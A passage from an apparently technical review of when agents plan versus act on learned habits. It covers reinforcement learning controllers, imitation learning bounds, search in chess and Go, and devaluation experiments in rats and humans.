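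The drawback of using this rule to save time is that the agent has to run the planner to find out how certain the planner's estimates are. Daw and colleagues suggest a variant that avoids this, in which the agent searches part of the way and decides at each stage whether to continue or use a stored value.

### Weighing speed against accuracy

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, estimate the benefit of planning without running the planner. Their habitual system keeps a probability distribution for the value of each action. From these distributions, the agent calculates how much it would gain on average by learning an action's true value. It plans if

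VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

where VPI is this *value of perfect information*, R̄ is the reward the agent has recently earned per second, and τ is the time planning takes. In the first example VPI is 1.5. If planning takes 2 seconds and the agent has been earning 0.5 per second, waiting costs 1.0 and the agent should plan. If it has been earning 1 per second, waiting costs 2.0 and it should act on habit.

With experience, the habit's distributions narrow and overlap less, so VPI falls. A simulated rat was still planning after 40 training trials but stopped after about 100. The model also reproduces an experiment in which people responded slowly while learning a rule, sped up once they knew it, and slowed again after the rule changed.

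The two models make different predictions for an animal that has practised choosing between two foods of very different value. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, it should act on habit, because estimating the values more precisely wouldn't change its choice. Daw and colleagues' rule doesn't depend on how the options compare, so the animal should keep planning. In 2011, Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

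Keramati and colleagues' rule treats the planner's answer as perfect. The agent therefore plans even at the very start of a task, when neither the planner nor the habit system has learned anything and planning doesn't yet help. Keramati and colleagues expect this phase to be short, because the planner learns quickly and can use what the agent sees or hears.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent that has stored a whole plan instead decides whether to reconsider it partway through. Bratman and colleagues propose that an agent should normally ignore options that conflict with its current plan. A *filter* removes these options with little computation, before the agent deliberates. An *override* lets some of them through, such as a much cheaper way to do the job. They call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and *bold* when it carries on with its plan.

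One example is Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a broken display and brings a new tube.

| What Rosie finds | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | Slightly better repair, but not worth the time spent deciding |
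| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | Wastes time |
| A spare tube of a different kind, worse than its own | Carries on | Saves time |
| A slightly better spare, when deciding would be easy | Carries on | Misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A slightly better spare, when Rosie has urgent work elsewhere | Carries on | Installs the worse tube but comes out ahead overall |

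No override can avoid every bad result in the table, because a less cautious Rosie is more likely to miss something worthwhile. The best setting depends on the stakes. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever it might not need a new one, but if two tubes are nearly identical, it should use the one it brought. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent could adjust its own override if it noticed too much fruitless deliberation or too many missed opportunities.

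In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. Their bold agents finished each plan before thinking again, while their cautious ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they spent less time deliberating. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because they gave up sooner on holes that had disappeared.

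### Learning when to plan

The rules above are all designed by hand. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a small controller to choose between a habit and a planner. The habit was four neural networks trained to copy the planner's actions on half of the tasks, so the other half were unfamiliar to it.

The controller can take one habitual action or trigger a short, medium or long plan, which the agent then carries out in full. Every action takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit for each step of the plan. Ten actions therefore take 10 units by habit and 15 with a ten-step plan. The agent's return is the negative of the total time, so values closer to zero are better.

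The controller's main signal is an uncertainty score based on how far the four networks disagree. When the actions are continuous, such as movements of a robot arm, the score is the variance of the networks' proposals. When the agent chooses from a list, the program averages the networks' probabilities and calculates the entropy of the result:

u(s) = −Σ over a of P̄(a) log P̄(a)

If all four networks give "left" 97% and "right" 3%, the score is 0.13. If two of them instead give "right" 97% and "left" 3%, the average is 50% each and the score rises to 0.69. The score would also be 0.69 if every network gave both options 50%, so it measures uncertainty shared by the networks as well as disagreement between them.

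The controller also receives the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, and its input includes the last four sets of these readings. Labiosa and Hanna withheld the state because a controller that received it could become unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations as the habit.

They tested it in five environments, with 30 training runs in each and 300 test episodes per run:

| Environment | Learned controller | Habit only | Best fixed plan length | Habit's share of the controller's choices |
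|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push (push three boxes onto targets) | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | 44% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key and unlock a door) | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | 24% |
| Fetch (move a robot arm around obstacles) | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation (steer around objects) | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | 20% |

The controller beat every fixed strategy in all five tasks, although the margin was small in DoorKey and Navigation. The benefit was clearest in Fetch, where the habit failed badly when used alone, yet the controller used it for 77% of its choices and took less than half as long as the best fixed planner.

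Labiosa and Hanna removed the controller's inputs one at a time to see which mattered. The average return across the five environments was −24.1 with all inputs, −43.5 without the history of earlier readings, and −36.8 without the uncertainty score. Removing the previous choice or the distance to the goal had much smaller effects, and the controller did better in Box Push without the distance (−20.9). The history probably helps because it shows whether the agent is making progress. In Box Push, where a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, the return without the history was −110.7.

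The controller also used the habit more when the penalty for planning was higher, and relied on it completely when every task was familiar. When a little randomness was added to the agent's movements, the habit's share of choices rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly replacing long plans, which have more time to go wrong.

In a further test on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the controller used the planner where the habit was uncertain, and the habit kept learning from the resulting plans. As the networks came to agree, the controller planned less, until it used only the habit. Labiosa and Hanna have not tested whether the controller would return to planning if the habit got worse, for example because new training made the networks forget old tasks.

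In all these experiments, the planner had a perfect world model, so the controller, unlike Daw and colleagues' rule, never had to account for possible errors in planning. The environment also didn't change while the agent planned, and the agent couldn't interrupt a plan once it had started.

### Planning in unfamiliar states

*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* describes Fast-TD-MPC, which has a learned world model and a simpler test for when to plan. It adds a small network that imitates TD-MPC2's planner. At each step, it measures how far the current state z, in the world model's internal representation, lies from the states the small network usually visits:

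g(z) = (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average of those states and Σ describes how they vary. If the state is a single number with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a state of 12 scores 1 and a state of 18 scores 16. The agent plans if the score is above a threshold and otherwise acts on habit. Calculating the score takes almost no time.

The system's results on 103 simulated control tasks are good, but planning on a fixed schedule did about as well on some of them. In the table, the threshold for the "distance test" is set so that 90% of the habit's usual states fall below it. The speed-ups are relative to planning at every step.

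| Task set | Always plan | Habit only | Distance test | Plan on a fixed 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (average return) | 820 | 623 | 785, 4.2× faster | 743, 4.1× faster |
| Meta-World (success) | 84% | 87% | 85%, 2.2× faster | 85%, 3.7× faster |
| MyoSuite (success) | 40% | 35% | 37%, 1.6× faster | 40%, 3.6× faster |
| ManiSkill2 (success) | 65% | 19% | 32%, 2.9× faster | 38%, 2.6× faster |

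On Meta-World the habit worked well without planning, so most of the planning was unnecessary. The distance test can't detect this, because the habit can succeed even in unfamiliar states. On ManiSkill2 both methods were much less successful than the planner, but their results varied too widely to rank them.

The reason to use the distance test is clearer when something unexpected happens, because a fixed schedule can't respond by planning more. Under the same five kinds of disturbance on DMControl, Fast-TD-MPC achieved 95% of TD-MPC2's return in half the time per step.

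### Language models that choose when to reason

A language model can make a similar choice between answering immediately and writing out its reasoning. Dualformer learned to make this choice by training on examples with and without search logs. Another approach is to reward correct answers and subtract a penalty for each token. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and 800 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of one from 70% to 90%. Reasoning is then worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.00025 per token. On an easier question, where the same reasoning raises the chance from 98% to 99%, the penalty must be below 0.0000125. A model trained this way has to learn to recognise which questions benefit from reasoning before it has done any.

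Labiosa and Hanna point to several methods from 2025, including Thinkless, that train the language model itself to decide when to reason. They argue that this approach is less adaptable than using a separate controller. RouteLLM uses a separate controller to send each request to a larger or smaller model, but that controller learned from a fixed set of preference data rather than from the results of its own choices. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that their method could also work for language models, but they have tested it only on movement and navigation.

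### When the situation is familiar but the goal is new

Signals based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity can miss a change in the goal. Suppose the courier has always turned left at the church to reach the market, but today the market's order is cancelled. The junction looks the same as ever, so four networks trained on her old trips would all output "left", and a distance test would detect nothing unusual. The agent would therefore act on habit.

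Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If someone tells the agent about a change, its planner can use the information immediately, but the stored values and the VPI calculated from them stay the same. Suppose long experience has settled the values of two actions at 10 and 9 with almost no uncertainty, so VPI is close to zero. If a new goal reduces the first action's value to 2, planning would gain 7 by switching to the second action, but VPI is still close to zero.

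An agent acting on an outdated habit may eventually return to planning. In Keramati and colleagues' simulation of revaluation, a change in what an outcome is worth, the habit continued at first. As the rewards stopped coming, the average reward fell, so the agent gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of the two actions also moved closer together, which raised the value of perfect information (VPI) until the agent started planning again. An agent that kept receiving its old rewards wouldn't be prompted to plan in this way.

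Labiosa and Hanna's controller might detect an outdated habit sooner, because it receives the distance to the current goal. If the habit were taking the agent to an old destination, recent readings would show that the agent was getting no closer. But they didn't test this, and many goals have no simple distance to measure. Bratman and colleagues' override is more direct, since a designer could set it to trigger reconsideration whenever the goal changes. The agent would then need to know which habits depended on the old goal, or else plan every decision until it had retrained those habits.

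## How much is lost when a plan is copied into a policy?

Even when the goal stays the same, an agent that acts on habit often does worse than it would by planning. The planner may recommend a poor action, which the policy then copies. The policy may fail to reproduce good recommendations, for example because it has too few adjustable numbers. Or the agent may reach states for which the planner never gave an example. If the courier takes one wrong turn, she may end up on streets that none of her training trips passed through.

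### Measuring the losses

Huh (2026), in *Amortized Feedback Planning*, compared a planner with habits trained on its choices in three simulated tasks. In these, the agent steers a craft in the wind, docks a vehicle that has to pay for accurate sensor readings, or moves a two-jointed robot arm to a target. The planner works out the current action together with rules for how later actions should respond to later observations. Huh ran it in states that a simpler policy had visited and trained a new policy on the first action of each plan. He then compared the new policy with the planner itself, replanning at every step. Lower costs are better:

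| Task | Cost when planning | Cost on habit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, mild penalties | 1.653 | 1.657 | +0.2% |
| Steering, direction-dependent penalties | 2.139 | 2.157 | +0.8% |
| Docking | 0.836 | 0.829 | −0.8% (could be chance) |
| Docking with noisier sensors in the second half | 3.953 | 4.052 | +2.5% |
| Robot arm | 6.290 | 6.738 | +7.1% |

The arm's policy took a few millionths of a second per decision on an ordinary processor, while the planner took 2.7 seconds on a graphics card.

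These differences combine all three kinds of loss, and Huh notes that the records don't show how much each contributed. But he also varied the planner and the policy separately. In the first steering task, stopping the planner's optimisation after 4 rounds instead of 80 raised the trained policy's cost by 5%, while 320 rounds brought no improvement over 80. On the arm, 320 rounds were no better than 30 and increased the time to build the policy from 58 seconds to 436.

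To test the fit, Huh gave the arm's policy a more flexible form and trained it on the same examples. Its cost fell from 6.738 to 6.687, closing about a ninth of the gap to the planner. The fit was visibly poor in docking with late noise, where at one time step the planner's average sensor setting was 0.21 and the trained policy's was 0.996.

The clearest measurement comes from a one-dimensional docking problem, where the best final action can be calculated exactly. The training examples came from Huh's method, which uses simulated futures to correct the actions of a simpler policy. On average, the corrected actions were only 0.0000046 worse than the optimum. The policy trained on them was 0.00053 worse, a gap about 115 times as large. Nearly all the loss at this step therefore came from copying the corrected actions into the policy.

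None of these experiments isolates the effect of unfamiliar states. For that, the main evidence comes from the theory of imitation learning.

### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. A policy π differs from the planner with probability ε, averaged over the states that the planner visits. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved that the policy's expected total cost J(π) satisfies

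J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + T²ε

where J(π⋆) is the planner's cost. One factor of T is there because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake. The other is there because that mistake can add up to 1 to the cost of every remaining step, if the policy never finds its way back.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the extra cost is 100. That is the worst possible total, so the bound guarantees nothing for a policy that agrees with its planner 99% of the time. The actual loss depends on what happens after a mistake. If the policy errs on 1% of steps and each error costs 1 and has no later effect, the average loss is 1. If the first error costs 1 on that step and on every later one, the average loss is 37.

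The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. With an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, the average loss is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra loss does grow quadratically in some problems.

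Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects examples from the states that the policy itself reaches:

1. Let the planner act, and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Train a policy on these examples.
3. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches. In early rounds, the planner can take over some of the steps so that the policy doesn't wander too far.
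4. Ask the planner what it would have done in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and keep whichever policy does best in a final test.

If the courier tends to miss the turn at the church, her second round of training will include the street beyond it and the planner's route back from there.

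To see why this helps, let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the planner takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare two runs. In one, the policy controls the first 60 steps and the planner does the rest. In the other, the policy controls 61. The two runs differ only in who chooses at step 61, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the probability of a mistake there. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives

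J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits. If a mistake adds at most 3 to the total cost, the bound for T = 100 and ε = 0.01 falls from 100 to 3. For a fixed u, it grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The improvement disappears if mistakes cannot be undone. In Labiosa and Hanna's Box Push puzzle, one wrong push can ruin the whole attempt, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again.

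DAgger also doesn't make the policy better at fitting its examples. Its guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and depends on the error of the best available policy on all the collected states. That error may be higher than on the planner's states alone, since the policy has to learn what to do in a wider range of situations. If the planner's advice is bad, DAgger trains the policy to follow it in more states.

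Giving advice in so many states is a burden for a human expert, but an agent with its own planner can consult it as often as its computing resources allow. Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner in this way to train a policy for *Super Mario Bros.*, and the policy outperformed those trained by earlier methods.

### When plain imitation is enough

Later work found that recordings of the expert can be enough. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic penalty isn't inherent in plain imitation, at least when training uses the log loss, −log π(a⋆), as PlayPolicy does.

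A simple case shows why. Suppose the planner always chooses the same action in a given state, and training selects from a million candidate policies, one of which copies the planner perfectly. For each flawed candidate, let ρ be the fraction of the planner's runs in which it disagrees with the planner at least once. After n recorded runs, training has probably ruled out every candidate whose ρ is much above log(1,000,000)/n, or about 1.38% for 1,000 runs. A candidate adds no cost in a run where it always agrees with the planner, and at most T in any other run. For T = 100, the expected extra cost is about 100 × 0.0138 = 1.38 or less. The older analysis applies the 1.38% to each step instead of each run, which multiplies the result by T again and gives 138, more than the maximum possible cost of 100.

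The argument holds only if one of the candidate policies copies the planner perfectly. Huh's arm policy probably fails this condition, since a more flexible form fitted the planner better. The agent must also use one policy throughout the task, because the quadratic growth returns if it learns a separate policy for each time step. The growth can also return if the planner chooses partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to DAgger's. Foster and colleagues proved that, when the conditions hold, consulting the planner during training brings no general improvement without further assumptions.

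They also trained copies of a simulated walker and of a program that plays the Atari game *BeamRider*, using episodes of different lengths. After adjusting for length, they found that the copies lost no more in long episodes than in short ones.

The loss is worse when actions are continuous. A policy can exactly match a choice between left and right, but it will rarely exactly match a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% per step is about 13,800 times its original size after 100 steps.

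This can happen even in a stable system, one that would settle down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two such systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well on the recorded states therefore destabilises one of the two systems.

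Exceptions to this result include *diffusion policies*, which can represent complicated distributions over actions, and policies that use *action chunking*, which means committing to a short sequence of actions at a time. Plain imitation also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied data as remedies. PlayPolicy already uses a form of chunking.

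Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of the difficult systems from their proof. Ordinary imitation accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and using chunks of four or eight actions did better still. But all the learned policies eventually did worse than random actions or no action, because in those two cases the system corrected disturbances by itself.

The proof assumes that the learner has only recordings and doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. An agent that copies its own planner usually has a world model and can request advice in new states, so it has ways to avoid the problem. The exponential growth is also a worst case. The walker that Foster and colleagues trained has continuous actions too, but its losses didn't grow exponentially.

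### Playing with and without search

Board games let us measure the loss directly, because a program can play with its search or with its network alone. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points lower can expect to win about one game in 200,000.

A recent chess program shows a smaller but still large gap between playing with and without search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives its rating as 1,658 when the network chooses moves alone and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move, which takes less than five seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Returns diminish as the search grows, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. The project also distilled the network into a much smaller one, which lowered this program's rating far less than removing search did. With 10,000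 searches per move, the small network was rated 2,697, about 417 points below the full network with the same amount of search but more than 1,000 above the full network without any.

Other chess networks play much better without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which became a standard point of comparison, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The program estimates the value of each available move and plays the one with the highest estimate, so it relies on stored values and isn't strictly a habit.

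The chess policy's rating depends on its opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that the policy was rated 2,895 in online blitz games against people but 2,299 in a tournament between chess programs. A rating gap between playing with and without search therefore means little unless both ratings come from games against the same opponents.

The strongest networks of this kind now come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program descended from AlphaZero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela's latest network design, which treats each square of the board as a separate input and made the full program more than 100 Elo points stronger. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, it learns from the search's visit counts. Wizwand's benchmark listing, *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament*, gives a Leela network of this type a rating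 of 2,374 when it plays its preferred move directly. The rating rises to 2,466 when it compares the values of the available moves, against 2,299 for the earlier transformer.

### Why a perfect copy may not be the best habit

A planner chooses its move assuming that it will also plan the moves that follow, but a policy that copies the planner has to play those later moves without planning. Suppose a sacrifice wins 90% of the time with accurate follow-up moves and loses otherwise, while a quiet move wins 60% of the time either way. The planner chooses the sacrifice. A policy that plays the right follow-up only half the time would win 45% of games with the sacrifice, so it should play the quiet move.

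Miłosz and colleagues give this kind of mismatch as one reason to continue training after imitation. The other is that the training games came from a player with search, and the network reaches different positions when it plays without search. They had Leela's network play against itself without search and rewarded it for results. To stop it from settling on a single line of play, they added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network rated highly.

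After about 2,000 training steps, the network's accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on chess puzzles and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves. Its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles gained the most puzzle accuracy but lost about 260 Elo points in actual play. As with the Go and Hex networks, higher accuracy didn't make the program a stronger player.

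Some of the planner's knowledge had survived the copying but did not determine the network's choice of move. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, it ranked the correct move second. The further training raised many of these moves to first place, but it recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller Leela network, which often identified a winning move in its middle layers and then replaced it with a safer one in its last layers.

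### When planning adds little

The gap is much smaller in many other tasks. Hamrick and colleagues turned off parts of MuZero's search and scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for full MuZero. These are the median scores:

| Use of search | Score |
|---|---|
| Only one step of lookahead, to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| Full search to compute training targets | 68.5% |
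| Full search to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and when acting after training | 100% |

The policy kept about 90% of its performance when it acted without search. Performance fell little on most tasks, but searching when choosing an action remained important in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright. The Go result fits the large losses in board games, where one tactical oversight can decide the result.

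More search didn't reliably help. With 625 simulations per decision, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. Replacing the learned world model with a perfect simulator raised the median by only about two points.

Hamrick and colleagues then replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first one, which examines every action, however unlikely the policy is to choose it. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. They attribute this to the value function, which is probably least accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that the world model's predictions also get worse for behaviour unlike that in its training data. In its experiments, planning failed completely in *Breakout* and in a simulated moon landing when the policy didn't guide the search.

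### When planning does harm

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found that adding a planner can lower performance even when the world model is accurate. They took MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions but doesn't plan with those predictions, and added the planner from TD-MPC2, which plans a short way ahead and relies on a learned value for everything after that.

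In one task, a simulated humanoid has to stand up. MR.Q's predictions of how many points a plan would earn were off by about 4, and TD-MPC2's by about 41. Yet planning lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234, so the accuracy of these predictions clearly didn't determine whether planning would help.

Chang and colleagues trace the harm to overestimated values. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 10, but the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 12.5, so an agent that searches for the best-looking action tends to find one it has overestimated.

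Normally, experience corrects such errors. If a policy takes an action that looks better than it is, the result is disappointing and the estimate falls. But when a planner chooses the actions and the value function still learns about the policy, this correction can fail. The update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where a is the planner's action and π(s′) is the action the policy would take next. Since the planner is in control, the agent may never try π(s′), and an inflated estimate for it can persist. The update then passes the error back to earlier states, and the planner's search for high values leads towards it.

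The obvious solution is to use the planner's next action in the update, but with standard settings this would require 256 searches per training step.

Chang and colleagues instead train ten value functions and use the lowest of the ten estimates, both in training and when the planner scores a sequence. The estimates tend to differ more for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones, so taking the minimum makes the agent less likely to choose unfamiliar actions. The table compares the resulting agent, MRS.Q, with MR.Q and with Wang and colleagues' BMPC, whose policy imitates its planner. Scores for the Gym tasks are scaled so that 1 is the score of an older algorithm, and scores for the other tasks are in thousands of points.

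| Task set | MR.Q, no planning | MR.Q with planning added | MRS.Q | BMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

Adding the planner alone more than halved the score on Gym, although it helped with the most complicated bodies, the humanoids with hands. Adding the ten value functions made up the loss on Gym and greatly improved scores on HumanoidBench. Using only two value functions lowered the scores by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, while using twenty instead of ten hardly improved them.

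On DeepMind Control, MRS.Q still did slightly worse than MR.Q, which does not plan, while BMPC did best. Chang and colleagues suspect that imitation does badly elsewhere because the planner's choices change quickly during training, which gives the policy an unstable target. On Gym, MRS.Q uses extra computation to plan at every step and maintain ten value functions, yet scores only about 5% more than an agent that acts directly from its policy.

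## What does a habit do when the goal or the world changes?

Even a perfect copy of a planner can choose badly once the goal changes, because it keeps giving the answers that suited the old goal. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1980s with *revaluation* experiments, in which they change how much an outcome is worth to an animal and check whether its behaviour changes.

### Rats that keep pressing

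Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and also gave them another food for free. Some rats then became ill after eating the pellets, and others after eating the free food. Those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less. Since both groups had been ill, illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

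No food arrives during the test, which prevents new learning (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). If pellets still arrived, a rat might stop pressing just because each press led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it already knows, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad.

Longer training changed the result in a later experiment by Adams, which Gershman and colleagues describe. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever, but extensively trained rats continued. An influential explanation, which *Hierarchical Action Control* summarises, is that practice strengthens a direct link between the lever and pressing until the link outweighs the rat's knowledge of what pressing produces.

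### The disputed evidence in people

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) found the same effect in people. Hungry volunteers pressed buttons to earn chocolates and corn chips. One group trained for two eight-minute sessions in one day, and the other trained for twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the foods until they no longer enjoyed it. In a three-minute test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that food, while the three-day group pressed for it about as much as for the other food.

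The result has been hard to repeat. De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments, two of them with Tricomi and colleagues' task, and longer training didn't strengthen habits in any of the five. In one of the others, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the two electrodes. The longer training there had only 99 trials, which may be too few to form a habit, but this can't explain why the two repeats of the original task also failed.

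*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* lists two more failures by other groups, but it also reports a success, in which people who trained for longer on a phone app became less sensitive to devaluation. The amount of practice is not the only factor, though, because the most engaged users were more likely to follow the new goal even though they had practised more and earned more rewards.

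Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, suggested that people form habits but usually correct them before acting. They had 22 people practise matching four symbols to four keys 4,000 times over four days, then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. Without time pressure, people showed no sign of a habit, learning the new keys in about 44 trials, compared with 40 after minimal practice.

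Hardwick and colleagues then made people respond on a fixed beat and varied how long before the beat the symbol appeared. When people had roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds after an accurate response became possible, these errors were 25 percentage points more common than after minimal practice. In a second group, which practiced for 20,000 trials over 20 days, they were another 10 points more common.

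Their model treats this as a race. The habitual response becomes ready at a time T_A, and the correct one replaces it at a later time T_B. If the two times vary independently, the chance of a habitual response at time t is

P(habit at t) = P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t)

Suppose that after 450 milliseconds the habitual response is ready on 90% of trials and the correct one on 40%. The person presses the old key when the habitual response is ready but the correct one is not, which happens on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of trials. Further practice makes the habitual response ready sooner, so there is a longer period in which the person can press the old key by mistake. In the model, this change alone was enough to predict the extra errors after 20 days.

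This experiment changed which key was correct but left people's goals the same. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) directly compared this kind of change with a change in what people wanted. Two groups had the same six days of training, learning how to respond to four organisations to earn pictures of faces or landscapes. One group then learned that two organisations required the opposite response. The other learned that one type of picture had lost its value, so they should stop responding to the organisations that led to it. The table shows how the share of old responses changed when people had longer to respond than the shortest interval, 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

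| Time to prepare | After the correct responses changed | After a picture lost its value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 s | −19 points | +4 points |
| 0.8 to 1.1 s | −27 points | +7 points |
| 1.1 to 1.4 s | −28 points | +6 points |

Extra time clearly helped people override an old response, but it didn't stop them working for a worthless picture. Some of the increases in the last column came from two participants who apparently did the opposite of what the instructions asked. People with little time also tended not to respond at all. When Rafei and colleagues adjusted for this, more time slightly reduced habit after a picture lost its value, though much less than after the required response changed.

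Participants may have made some of the responses to worthless pictures because they were mistaken about which organisation led to which picture. Their knowledge of these links fell from 93% to 79% over the training. An agent that has forgotten what its actions produce will fail a revaluation test even if it is trying to plan.

Habits can also slow people down without causing errors. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment in which people took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value. The delay grew with training but appeared only under time pressure. The evidence for habits in people is therefore fairly strong when the required response changes, but weaker when the outcome's value changes, as it did in the rat experiments.

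### Why a stored value changes slowly

Suppose a rat can choose food, worth 10, or water, worth 4, and the food then becomes worthless. A planner that knows this compares 0 with 4 and chooses water immediately.

An agent that relies on stored values has to try the food again before its estimate falls. After each choice, it moves the stored value Q a fraction of the way towards the reward r it has just received. With a fraction of 0.1, the update is

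Q ← Q + 0.1 (r − Q)

Each worthless meal reduces the food's stored value by a tenth, so after n meals the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. After eight meals it is 4.30, still more than 4, and after nine it is 3.87. The agent makes nine bad choices and switches to water on the tenth. With each bad choice it loses the 4 it could have had from water, a total of 36.

How long this takes depends on how bad the food has become:

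| New value of the food | Bad choices before switching | Total reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 19 |
| 0 | 9 | 36 |
| −10 | 4 | 56 |

The agent detects a disaster faster than a slight disadvantage, but it may never detect an improvement in the option it isn't choosing. Suppose water becomes worth 20 while food stays at 10. The agent's stored value for water is still 4, so it keeps choosing food unless it sometimes tries water at random.

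The delay can be longer when the choice comes several steps before the food. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive representations* that a local change in the world usually requires only a local change in a planner's model, but can affect stored values in many other states.

A policy trained to copy a planner stores no value estimate that rewards could correct. It can choose food that has become worthless a thousand times without changing, because it learns from the planner's choices and not from rewards. To change it, the agent has to run the planner with the new goal and retrain the policy on the planner's new choices. Old examples can slow this retraining. If the training set contains 900 examples of choosing food in a certain state, a policy that doesn't take the goal as an input needs more than 900 examples of choosing water there before water becomes its more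 probable choice. Deleting or relabelling the old examples avoids this problem.

### Storing where actions lead

An agent can store something more flexible than a value. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future. It discounts later visits in the same way as later rewards. For an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy π, the entry for a future state x is

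M(s, a, x) = E[ Σ over t of γᵗ × 1(s_{t+1} = x) ]

where 1(…) is 1 if the agent is in state x at that step and 0 otherwise. The agent stores the reward of each state separately and combines the two when it chooses:

Q(s, a) = Σ over x of M(s, a, x) R(x)

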